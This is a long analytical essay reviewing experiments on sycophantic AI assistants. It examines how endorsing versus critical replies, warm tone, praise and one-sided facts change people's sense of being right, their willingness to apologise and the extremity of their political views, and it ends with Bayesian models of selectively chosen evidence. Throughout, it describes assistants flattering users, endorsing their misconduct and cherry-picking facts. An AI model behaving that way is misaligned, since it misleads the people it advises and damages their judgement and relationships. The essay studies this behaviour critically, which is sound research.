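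Both replies contain praise, so comparing them shows what a friendlier tone adds to praise but not what the praise itself does. If being called thoughtful makes people feel more in the right, it would do so in both groups, and the difference between them would not reflect that effect.

The coefficient for endorsement would instead include any effect of the praise. The plain endorsing reply changes the verdict of the plain critical one, but it also describes the man as thoughtful instead of citing "a lack of consideration". The 2.07-point difference therefore reflects both a favourable verdict and a favourable description of him. Praise might account for almost none of that difference, because "you're not in the wrong" already answers his question, or for a good deal of it, because a person who believes they acted thoughtfully has a reason to accept the verdict.

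A model can give this kind of praise without gushing. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* notes that the models seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to endorse them in neutral, academic-sounding language. In its example, a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model described the user's actions as "unconventional" but attributed them to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". That sentence isn't warm, but it presents a long deception as a sign of sincerity. Removing friendly greetings and hearts from such a reply would leave its most flattering claim in place.

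The example also differs from the experiment's pregnancy replies, which state their verdict in the opening lines. Readers given such a clear answer may have relied little on tone. Tone might do more to convey approval when a reply only implies that the user behaved well, but the experiment did not test such replies.

### Softer blame and firmer reassurance

The rewriting softened the criticism of the man and dropped the suggestion that his insensitivity has kept his sister-in-law at a distance. It also made the endorsing verdict firmer, changing "not in the wrong" to "definitely not in the wrong".

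Both changes should make readers of the warm versions feel more in the right, even if warmth itself has no effect. The estimated increases are 0.15 and 0.08 points, though neither is distinguishable from zero. If warmth and wording both raise the ratings, the effect of warmth alone is even smaller than these estimates, which strengthens the case that a friendly tone has little effect.

The warm manner and the wording may instead have opposite effects. People may take criticism better from someone who seems to be on their side. If a warm manner by itself lowered criticised readers' rightness ratings by 0.3 and the gentler wording raised them by 0.45, the net effect would be the observed 0.15, even though both effects were larger. Among readers of endorsing replies, a warm manner might arouse suspicion while the word "definitely" offset it. Near-perfect cancellation in both groups would be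 quite a coincidence, but the design cannot rule it out.

It is also unclear how much difference readers noticed between the two styles, because the questionnaire did not ask how friendly or flattering the reply seemed. The warm style raised moral trust in the assistant among readers of critical replies, which is indirect evidence that people noticed it. But the plain endorsing reply is already courteous, telling the man that his wish to share the news is understandable and that he should not feel guilty. The experiment therefore compared a polite assistant with a friendlier one, and neither was cold. The replies came from a version of GPT-4o that predates the update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, and neither style was as effusive as that update.

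### Verdict, reasons and the other person

Even without the praise, the coefficient for endorsement would reflect more than whether the reply sided with the man. The plain critical reply explains why his timing was bad, points out that the news was also his wife's to share, and says he could have waited and told his parents in private. The endorsing replies mention the sister-in-law's loss, but they treat her tears as something that happens when emotions run high and offer no alternative to what he did.

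Someone who reads the critical reply therefore learns that they are to blame, why, what the other person's situation was and what would have been a better choice. Any of these could make an apology seem more appropriate. The 1.34-point drop in repair intention might come from telling people they are right, or from failing to show them what there is to repair. Developers would need a different fix for each. If the drop comes from leaving out the other person's perspective, an assistant could do some good by fully describing the sister-in-law's position, even if it still concluded that the man had done nothing wrong.

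Pulipaka and colleagues wrote pairs of replies that separate some of these parts. The pairs answer 50 prompts, 20 of them from the same Reddit forum. Both replies in a pair have the same warm opening sentence and the same reasoning, but one reaches the warranted judgement and the other sides with the user. Every reply is between 90 and 140 words, so length cannot explain a difference. The pairs were built to test automatic scoring of AI models, not to measure effects on people. If participants read them, though, any difference in how right they felt would come from the conclusion alone. Changing only the opening would isolate the effect of warmth in the same way.

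This method can produce replies that read oddly, because their reasons point towards blame but their conclusion excuses the user. In real sycophantic replies, the reasons usually match the conclusion. The bundled replies that Cheng and colleagues used are closer to what people meet in practice, and the endorsing ones were GPT-4o's own answers. Their experiment gives a good estimate of the effect of replacing a critical answer with an endorsing one, but it cannot attribute that effect to any single part of the answer.

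### Imagining someone else's quarrel

Participants had no stake in these disputes. Their average age was 38, and about a quarter of them had to imagine being a 15-year-old girl who had hurt her mother. They rated the behaviour from the poster's point of view, so some may have reported what they thought a person would believe after receiving that reply. This probably inflates the effect of endorsement, because the verdict is the most obvious part of the reply to base an answer on. In the live experiment, where people discussed their own conflicts, the effect on how right they felt was about half as large.

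The experiment may instead understate the effect of warmth. Kind words may affect people more when they are hurt, ashamed or lonely, and a volunteer reading about a stranger's Christmas is unlikely to be any of these. A single reply also gives no time for a relationship to develop, and someone who has confided in a friendly assistant for weeks might give its judgement more weight. The small effects of tone in this experiment are therefore poor evidence of how tone affects people who are in distress or attached to a particular chatbot.

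Cheng and colleagues also checked whether personal traits changed the effect of endorsement. Endorsement raised rightness ratings more among people with favourable attitudes to AI, but this pattern did not recur reliably in the live experiment. They did not report the same checks for tone, so the averages could hide an effect of friendly style on some readers.

The results are further limited because the study used only four quarrels. The researchers selected cases in which the Reddit verdict and GPT-4o disagreed, which suits a study of sycophancy but leaves out disputes where the two agree. Ratings of rightness were about half a point lower in two of the scenarios than in the pregnancy scenario. The regressions adjust for such differences but assume that warmth has the same effect in every scenario. The confidence intervals account for chance variation in who took part, but not in which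 quarrels the researchers chose or how GPT-4o phrased the sixteen replies, so they understate the uncertainty about friendly replies in general.

### Would a plainer style help?

Cheng and colleagues infer from these results that "stylistic modifications are unlikely to be effective as interventions". The estimates support this for one kind of modification, making a reply less friendly while keeping its endorsement. If a reader saw the plain version instead of the warm one, their rating of their own rightness would fall only slightly, from about 5.35 to about 5.27, and their willingness to make amends would rise from roughly 3.7 to 3.8.

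The inference goes too far if "style" includes compliments, as it does in ordinary speech and in much public discussion of flattering chatbots. The experiment doesn't show whether an endorsing reply would persuade people less without the word "thoughtful", or that praise is harmful.

Developers also usually change a model's style by retraining it or altering its instructions, rather than by editing finished replies, and this can change what the model says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to sound warmer also made them agree more often with users' mistakes. If a cooler style made a model endorse bad behaviour less often, it could reduce harm considerably, even though friendliness itself has little direct effect on readers. The experiment could not detect this benefit because the researchers fixed the verdict in advance. A company that introduces a plainer personality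 would need to measure how often its model still sides with users who are in the wrong.

Other small fixes that leave the endorsement in place have not worked better. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices about the assistant's sycophancy and found that they changed how people saw the assistant but did not reduce its effect on them.

Researchers could answer the question about praise fairly easily. They could delete the sentence that calls the man thoughtful from the plain endorsing reply to the pregnancy scenario, then compare the edited reply with the original. Ratings in the existing experiment have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so detecting a difference of 0.3 points with 80% power would take about 450 readers per version. Adding the same compliment to a critical reply would show whether praise can make people feel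 more in the right even when the assistant tells them they are wrong.

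## If tone is held constant, does endorsement still change people?

Study 2a varied the friendliness of a reply and found little effect on how right people felt. Two sets of live-chat experiments did the reverse, keeping the assistant's manner the same and changing only how it responded to the user's view. Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing assistant with a disapproving one and found clear effects on people's judgement of their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, led by Lujain Ibrahim, mainly compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one. It found small effects on how people saw their friends and families, and none on how much people blamed the other person in a conflict. Cheng and Lee co-wrote both papers. All the assistants were versions of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

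### Eight turns about a real quarrel

For study 3, Cheng and colleagues looked for people who had experienced an everyday conflict like one of four examples: going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, telling a friend's crush about the friend's feelings, leaving a sibling off a party list, and talking at length about a new relationship to a friend in the middle of a breakup. They recruited 1,713 people and excluded 881 who had experienced nothing "very similar". The final sample was 800. Each participant wrote down their side of a real conflict and then discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds.

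The researchers chose these situations because a reasonable person could side with either party and the stakes were low enough to avoid much distress. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two assistants. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The two prompts were otherwise the same, and included instructions to "maintain a polite, respectful, and empathic tone" and to acknowledge the user's feelings when appropriate.

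Both prompts also told the assistant not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it, for example by asking "Should I apologize?" So the disapproving assistant was not supposed to volunteer that the user owed someone an apology. If its users were more willing to make amends, it is more likely because the assistant changed how they saw the quarrel than because it told them what to do, although some will have asked for advice and received it.

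The effects below compare the endorsing assistant with the disapproving one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Effect of endorsement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rightness judgement | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Repair intention | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Performance trust | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
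| Moral trust | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Intention to use the assistant again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

The width of the intervals implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for people's sense of being right and 1.9 for their willingness to make amends. Endorsement raised people's sense of being right by about 0.63 standard deviations, a large effect for a single conversation about a past event. It lowered their willingness to make amends by about 0.26 standard deviations, a modest effect.

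Adjusting for the type of conflict and participants' traits barely changes either figure, but it shrinks the effects on trust by about a third, to 0.29 for performance trust and 0.31 for moral trust. The smaller figures are not necessarily more accurate, because the researchers measured one of the traits, general attitude to AI, after the chat. If a pleasant conversation improved people's opinion of AI in general, adjusting for that opinion removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

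### Where people ended up

In the published regressions, the average rightness rating was about 4.1 after the disapproving chat and 5.1 after the endorsing one, where 4 is the midpoint. So after eight rounds with an assistant that treated their conduct as morally unacceptable, people were on average undecided about whether they had been right. The average repair ratings were about 4.7 and 4.2 respectively, so even people the assistant had endorsed leaned slightly towards making amends.

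In study 2a, where participants imagined being in someone else's quarrel, the average rightness rating was about 5.3 after endorsement and 3.2 after criticism. Ratings after endorsement were similar in the live experiment, and the effect there was smaller mainly because criticism left people less convinced that they were wrong. That makes sense if people defend their own conduct more stubbornly than a stranger's. But the comparison is loose, because a Reddit community had blamed the poster in the imagined quarrels, while the real quarrels were ambiguous.

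The ambiguity also affects what counts as harm. Neither assistant based its verdict on the facts, so presumably some participants who had behaved badly were told they were fine, and others who had done little wrong were told they were at fault. Study 3 shows that an assistant can shift people's moral judgement of themselves by a full point in a direction chosen at random. It does not show that the people who felt less in the right saw their quarrel more accurately. An unnecessary apology may do less harm than a missing one, but an assistant that talks people into guilt they don't deserve is not giving good advice.

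### The missing other person

The two assistants differed in more than their verdicts. The endorsing assistant seldom raised the other person's point of view, and it mentioned other people less often than the non-endorsing one did in every round from the second to the seventh. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the replies for this analysis. Two experts checked 100 replies for each label and agreed with each other about 85% of the time.

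Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus may explain why people became less willing to make amends, but they did not vary it separately from the verdict. The difference in focus may have been hard to avoid, because an assistant almost has to describe how an action affected the other person to argue that it was wrong, but can argue that it was reasonable using only the user's own reasons.

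### An assistant that takes no side

Ibrahim's team ran five preregistered studies between January and April 2026, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. An affirming assistant agreed with users and supported their reasoning, while a neutral one presented several perspectives without openly agreeing or disagreeing. Two of the studies also included a challenging assistant that offered counterarguments.

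To produce a neutral assistant, the researchers gave GPT-4o a prompt that asked for no particular stance, then passed each reply through the model again to remove any remaining validation or affirmation. They needed the second step because the model already tends to affirm users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured this tendency in an unmodified model across 30 decision tasks. On average, 62% of the considerations the model raised favoured the option the participant already leaned towards, and the share exceeded half in 28 of the tasks.

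In the first study, participants described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI system. They rated emotional support (understanding and care) as much more important from a person, by 0.77 standard deviations. The difference was 0.64 standard deviations for esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths), and there was almost no difference for practical information.

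In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the affirming or the neutral assistant. Those who used the affirming one rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on esteem support than the other group rated the neutral one. They also felt that it gave them more certainty, but found it no more informative. The higher esteem ratings are close to a manipulation check, since the researchers built the assistant to validate people. The difference in emotional support is more interesting, because both assistants had the same instructions on tone.

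A third study, with 592 participants, examined how this affects people's expectations of their next conversation. Before the chat, participants named the person they would normally take such a problem to. Afterwards they rated how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the affirming assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 standard deviations, p = 0.03) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (0.26, p = 0.002). Both effects were somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than across the whole sample, which also included people who had named romantic partners. The researchers did not observe whether people then avoided the conversation or found it harder. Feeling that one has talked enough may even be a good outcome if the talk was useful.

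### Three weeks of affirmation

The fourth study followed 1,364 people from a sample that resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers assigned them to the affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, each on a topic they chose from a list of sixteen. In each topic, the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do some damage. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations.

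By the end, people in the affirming group were almost as inclined to seek advice from their assistant as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70), a difference of 0.20 standard deviations that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022).

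This second result gave the paper its title, but social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though one the researchers had listed in advance. Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI over human advice shifted. Compared with the neutral group, the affirming group felt no less understood by other people, showed no less intellectual humility and did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person. Time spent with others did not change relative to the neutral group, and emotional well-being did not differ between the assistants. A fifth of a point on a satisfaction scale is a small change, though the total effect would be substantial if it held across hundreds of millions of users.

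Ibrahim's team explain the fall in satisfaction as the result of people comparing their friends with an assistant that makes them feel almost as well understood. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by their assistant. In the affirming group the margin was only 0.13. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, attributed 41% of the fall in satisfaction to the narrower margin. The analysis is suggestive at best, because the margin partly depends on how understood people feel by their friends, which probably goes along with being satisfied with those friends whatever an assistant does. The researchers also randomised the assistants but not the feeling of being understood, so other differences between people could produce the same correlation.

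Two less prominent results bear more directly on judgement. People in the affirming group felt more certain of their views than those in the challenging group, but not significantly more certain than those in the neutral group. They also reported stronger intentions to act on the assistant's advice, which a content analysis found was less considerate of others and more self-focused. Affirmation could therefore lead someone to follow advice that makes them treat a friend worse, even if their beliefs about the friend don't change.

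### Which assistant people choose

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, in random order and under the names Model A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. About a third would have picked each assistant if the style had made no difference, but 54.6% picked the affirming one.

People who chose the affirming assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objectivity. Ibrahim's team conclude that a menu of personalities is unlikely to protect users, since many would pick the affirming one. But their participants chose by feel after three exchanges with each assistant. People might choose differently if the options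 were labelled "agrees with you" and "points out what you may have missed", particularly if they were facing a decision that mattered to them.

### Does endorsement do the damage, or does criticism do the good?

In a separate preregistered experiment with 1,099 participants, Ibrahim's team tested a simpler explanation for the fall in social satisfaction, that discussing a conflict with an affirming assistant makes people think worse of the other person. After one conversation, participants who had used the affirming assistant did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and their perspective-taking was no lower.

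This does not fit easily with study 3. If endorsement makes people surer that they were right and less inclined to apologise, they should also blame the other party more. The obvious difference is the comparison group. Study 3 has only two ratings, 5.1 after endorsement and 4.1 after disapproval, and the researchers took none before the chat. People who have just written out their own side of a story may well start near 5. If so, endorsement would have barely changed their ratings, and nearly all of the effect would come from the disapproving assistant lowering them. If people start near 4, the effect would come from endorsement raising their ratings. Study 3 had no control group, which would help to settle this. Rathje and colleagues did include control groups in their experiments on political opinion.

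The outcomes also differ, so the null result on blame does not show that affirmation has no effect on how right people feel. After an affirming chat, the man who cancelled on his sister the night before the move might decide he was entitled to cancel, while still accepting that she had every reason to be angry. His rightness rating would then rise without any increase in how much he blamed her.

The null result on blame does carry some weight, because the study was fairly large. With 1,099 people in two equal groups, it would have a 99% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, the size of study 3's effect on repair. If affirmation accounted for only half of such an effect and criticism for the rest, the chance of detecting affirmation's share would fall to about 58%. So a substantial effect on blame is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

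The result on perspective-taking also weakens the explanation that Cheng and colleagues offered for study 3. The neutral assistant was meant to present multiple perspectives, and the affirming one to support the user's. If leaving out the other person's perspective were enough to make people self-absorbed, the affirming group should have shown less perspective-taking, but it did not. Perhaps people already know what the other person thinks, because they have heard it from them, and need someone to say that the other person has a point.

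#### The case against a neutral baseline

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lacked a neutral group, which they explain by noting that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. If someone describes a dubious plan and asks how to carry it out, an assistant that answers without commenting on the plan can seem to accept it. If so, comparing affirming assistants with neutral ones would understate the effect of endorsement, because both groups would receive some approval.

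The preprint offers some support. Two trained students classified 800 replies to advice questions and other personal statements as disapproving, openly affirming, implicitly affirming or neutral. They agreed on only 49%, and mostly disagreed over whether a reply was neutral or implicitly affirming. When the choice was only between disapproval and open affirmation, they agreed on 84%. Neutrality is evidently hard for outside readers to identify, but the students' disagreement does not show how the person with the problem would take the same reply.

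The objection is strongest against a neutral assistant that answers the question and ignores the user's conduct. Ibrahim's team meant their assistant to set out several points of view, which is harder to mistake for consent. Participants could tell it apart from the affirming one, judging by the large differences in emotional and esteem support. But they may have noticed less enthusiasm without hearing any objection to their conduct.

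If Cheng and colleagues are right that users hear neutrality as approval, then removing endorsement without replacing it will not make users who are in the wrong any more likely to apologise. The assistant would have to tell them that there is a problem. The same is true if neither neutral nor affirming replies change people's views. But under the first explanation, today's assistants are to blame for making people more self-righteous than they would otherwise be, whereas under the second they are to blame only for failing to correct people who were already self-righteous.

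The right baseline also depends on whether the user did anything wrong. When the user is clearly at fault, an honest adviser would criticize them, so comparing a sycophantic reply with a critical one measures what the user loses. Users in Study 2a were at fault, at least by Reddit's standards. The conflicts in Study 3 were ambiguous by design, so disapproval was no better founded than endorsement, and an even-handed reply would have been a fairer baseline.

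*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a follow-up by members of both teams, does not settle this question. All 2,610 participants talked to an assistant about a real conflict. The assistant always had study 3's endorsing instructions, and only the on-screen warning differed. Even the most explicit warning lowered people's sense of being right by only 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.02. The researchers suspect that sycophancy's influence survives a warning because it works by making people feel understood and cared for, which the warnings did not reduce. But the study had no neutral or critical group, so it is also possible that the endorsing chat left most people roughly where they began and there was little influence for a warning to remove.

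Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questions the human baseline used to judge how often models endorse people. Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert replies may be a poor guide to how people treat each other face to face, where they flatter too. Cheng and colleagues replied that any single human baseline is imperfect, because users treat an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a source of neutral opinion all at once. They chose the judgement of outsiders with no stake in the conflict as one common expectation, and got similar results with paid online raters. Meng's objection affects the claim that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, but not the results for the 800 people in study 3, whose assistants differed only by instruction.

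### Equal instructions, unequal warmth

All of this assumes that the matched prompts produced equally warm conversations, which is doubtful in both sets of experiments. In study 3, participants rated the endorsing assistant 0.45 points higher on the moral trust scale, which included whether the assistant was considerate and genuine and had goodwill. Ibrahim's team may have widened the difference in warmth by using a second pass to remove "validating or affirming language" from the neutral replies. That pass could easily have deleted a sentence such as "it makes sense that you're upset", which validates a feeling without endorsing anything.

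An endorsing assistant could seem warmer for two reasons. The model may write kinder sentences when it agrees with the user, in which case warmth is a confounding factor and the experiments have not isolated endorsement. Or the sentences may be equally kind, but people feel more warmly towards someone who takes their side, in which case warmth is part of how endorsement works. Participants' ratings cannot distinguish these explanations, because participants know whose side the assistant took. Researchers could distinguish them by removing the verdicts from the transcripts and asking independent readers how friendly the remaining text is. Cheng and colleagues agree that separating out emotional validation is critical for designing remedies, in the reply that Simanaitis quotes.

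An accidental difference in warmth could matter more for some outcomes than for others. In study 2a, deliberately switching to the voice of a close friend plausibly changed rightness and repair by no more than about half a point in either direction. A side effect of the prompts is unlikely to have been stronger than that, so it could not account for the 1.03-point difference in rightness, though it might explain part of the smaller difference in repair. The results from Ibrahim's team are the most open to this explanation, because a warm manner might lead people to feel understood, expect friends to be hard work and prefer an assistant's company even without any endorsement. The team's experiments did not vary warmth separately.

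## Do one-sided facts or validation move people's opinions?

Study 3 had no control group, so it could not show whether endorsement makes people surer of themselves or criticism makes them less sure. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included one in its experiments on American politics, which had 3,285 participants in all. Compared with that group, people became slightly more extreme in their views after talking to an agreeing chatbot and slightly less extreme after talking to a disagreeing one. The third experiment also tested the effects of one-sided facts and approval separately. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while approval mainly made the chat more enjoyable.

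### Gun control, abortion and pets

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans in four groups had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was told to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control. Another's was told to question that view and open the person up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and the control group talked to one about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the chat, participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

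Extremity is distance from the midpoint of the scale, so a supporter of gun control who becomes more supportive and an opponent who becomes more opposed both count as more extreme, even if their average opinion stays the same. This measure suits a study of sycophancy because a chatbot that agrees with everyone should push people apart rather than all in one direction.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports effects that appear to come from the first experiment. Relative to the pet chat, the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28. If a point of extremity is a point on a 100-point scale of support, the validating chatbot would move someone from 80 to about 83. These shifts are small, but they followed a single short conversation on a subject that most Americans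 have heard argued for years.

An experiment with only the validating and challenging chatbots would have found a gap of 4.96 points. Validation accounts for 54% of that gap and challenge for the rest, so the effect of sycophancy would have looked almost twice as large as it was. Study 3 made this kind of two-way comparison, but about people's conduct rather than their politics. People may defend the two differently, so the same split may not apply, but it would be surprising if criticism had contributed nothing.

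Rathje and colleagues state without qualification that the challenging chatbot reduced extremity and certainty. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* summarises the same research more cautiously, saying that explicitly validating or challenging chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Both descriptions are fair. The fall of 2.28 points is relative to people who talked about pets, so it is a real reduction and not just a smaller increase. But it did not depend on disagreement alone, since in the third experiment a challenging chatbot without facts left people about as extreme as a validating one without facts.

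GPT-4o without special instructions did not make participants' opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. Developers commonly train assistants to stay balanced on politics, so the model may have had little slant. The result is weak evidence about personal quarrels, where Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o endorsed users nearly as often as an assistant built to be sycophantic.

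The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Praise is one obvious explanation, because facts about gun control have no bearing on how empathetic someone is. But the chatbots also agreed with people, and agreement on a hard subject can make you feel clever even without compliments. After three weeks of conversations, Ibrahim's team found no such effect from an affirming assistant compared with a neutral one. The effect may be short-lived, or it may depend on how strongly the chatbot validates people.

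### With and without facts

The third experiment had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers dropped the chatbot that had no special instructions and made two versions of each of the others, one that gave facts about the topic and one that only validated or disagreed. The invented replies below, to someone who wants stricter gun laws, show the difference.

| | With facts | Without facts |
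|---|---|---|
| Validating | "You're right. Japan has strict gun laws and very few gun deaths." | "You're right, and you've clearly thought hard about this." |
| Challenging | "I'm not convinced. Gun murders in America fell in the 1990s while the number of guns grew." | "I'm not convinced. Could a reasonable person see this differently?" |

When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the challenging one. Iyer reports no such difference between the chatbots without facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts caused the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, and that validation drove enjoyment.

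A difference in one column and none in the other is not enough to establish this without a test of the interaction. If the participants were spread evenly over the four chatbots and a pet chat, there were about 237 in each group. With σ as the standard deviation within a group, the smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect between the two chatbots without facts would be

2.8 × √(σ²/237 + σ²/237) ≈ 0.26σ

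and for the interaction it would be 0.36σ.

The experiment is more sensitive than those figures suggest, because participants also rated their views beforehand. Most people's opinion of abortion after a ten-minute chat is close to what it was before. If the two ratings correlate at 0.9, adjusting for the first reduces the standard deviation to 44% of its original size, which makes a difference of about 0.11 original standard deviations detectable. Validation alone is therefore unlikely to have a moderate effect on political views, though the experiment could have missed an effect of about a point.

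#### What counts as validation

The experiment separates evidence from approval, but it doesn't show that content matters and tone does not. Validation without facts still has content, since "You're right" is an endorsement, and the same replies probably also include some praise and a friendlier manner.

That mixture makes the enjoyment result hard to interpret, since people may have enjoyed hearing that they were right, the compliments, or simply a pleasant chat. The result on extremity is easier to interpret. The two chatbots without facts differed in endorsement and almost certainly in tone, yet these differences together hardly changed how extreme people's views were. Neither is likely to have had a large effect by itself, unless the two effects cancelled out.

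Every chatbot that offered supporting facts also told people they were right, so the facts may have been persuasive only in combination with that approval. People might be less inclined to look for flaws in evidence from a friendly source. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested the related idea that flattery makes unwelcome information easier to accept, and found no evidence for it. The replies with facts may also have been longer and more specific, which can make a reply more persuasive whatever the facts are.

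No chatbot combined approval with balanced facts either. Developers would find that combination the most interesting, because if people enjoy the approval but change their minds because of the evidence, an assistant could stay pleasant and stop hardening opinions by including facts from the other side. The results suggest this, but the experiment did not test it. It would also be odd to talk to an assistant that says you are right about gun control and then gives three good reasons to think otherwise.

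#### Why a verdict may matter more in a quarrel

In the quarrel experiments, endorsement had large effects even though the assistant had no facts beyond what the user had told it. This may be partly because endorsement was compared with blame, but the subject may matter too. Someone who asks whether they treated their sister badly is asking for an outsider's judgement, so "you did the right thing" is evidence, though poor evidence. Someone who supports gun control already knows that millions of people agree, so one more endorsement adds little, and less than a statistic they had not heard before.

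Reasons and facts are also hard to tell apart in a quarrel. "People who never say no to their families often burn out" is a general claim, but the assistant has picked it because it excuses the man who cancelled on his sister. It may work in the same way as a favourable crime statistic. If so, leaving out the other person's perspective, as Cheng and colleagues observed, would be the personal equivalent of presenting one-sided facts about politics.

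### How true examples can mislead

One-sided facts can be accurate, and people ought to change their minds in response to accurate facts. The trouble comes from how the assistant picks them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, set this out with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

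Suppose a mother thinks there is a 50% chance that phones make teenagers unhappy. She tells an assistant that she suspects they do, and it describes a study in which teenagers who used their phones heavily were unhappier. Had the assistant picked the study at random, she might reasonably think this result twice as likely if her suspicion were true as if it were false. She doubles her odds. The assistant then describes four similar studies, and she doubles her odds after each one.

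| Supporting studies | Odds that she is right | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about how the studies were chosen. The assistant looked for studies that fit what she had said, and it would have found five whether or not phones do harm. The chance of seeing them was the same either way, so the ratio is 1, and she should still be at 50%. If she had said that the worry about phones was overblown, she could have reached 97% confidence in that instead.

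Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. In their model, a user has seen some initial data d₀ and holds several possible hypotheses with different probabilities. The user picks one of them, h*, in proportion to those probabilities and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant would ignore h* and draw its next example from the world as it is, and over many examples the user would converge on the truth, provided the truth was among the hypotheses. A sycophantic assistant draws the example d₁ from the world as it would be if h* were true. The user takes it for an ordinary observation and updates. Averaged over all the hypotheses the user might have named and all the examples the assistant might have given, the result is

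E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

If a hundred parents are undecided about whether phones are harmful, about fifty tell the assistant that they are and become 97% sure of it. The other fifty say that phones are harmless and become 97% sure of that. The group has learned nothing and its average belief is still 50%, as it was before, but no one is undecided any more. A measure of extremity like the one in the political experiments would detect this change, but a measure of average opinion would not.

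The model has no term for praise or warmth, and it does not assume that the user wants to be right or avoids bad news. A perfectly rational person who mistakes a selected example for a random one would be misled in the same way.

#### When the supply of facts is limited

An assistant that reports only true facts cannot always find one that supports the user's opinion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this case. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot receives two new facts and reports one of them. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic but factual one picks a fact that supports the user's opinion if there is one.

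If the user's opinion is false, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If the opinion is true, the chance is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. A supporting fact from this chatbot is therefore some evidence for the opinion, but it should multiply the odds by only 0.84 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.31, compared with 1.5 for a supporting fact chosen at random. The table extends this calculation to chatbots with more facts to choose from.

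| Facts to choose from | Chance of finding support if the opinion is true | Chance if it is false | What one supporting fact should do to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | × 1.31 |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | × 1.07 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.4% | × 1.006 |

If a chatbot picks five supporting facts from a pool of ten, an undecided person who knows they were selected should move from 50% to about 51% confidence, while someone who thinks they were drawn at random would reach 88%. There are far more than ten statistics about gun control, so a chatbot can nearly always find one that supports a given side.

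Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic and could invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but it stayed significantly above the impartial baseline even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

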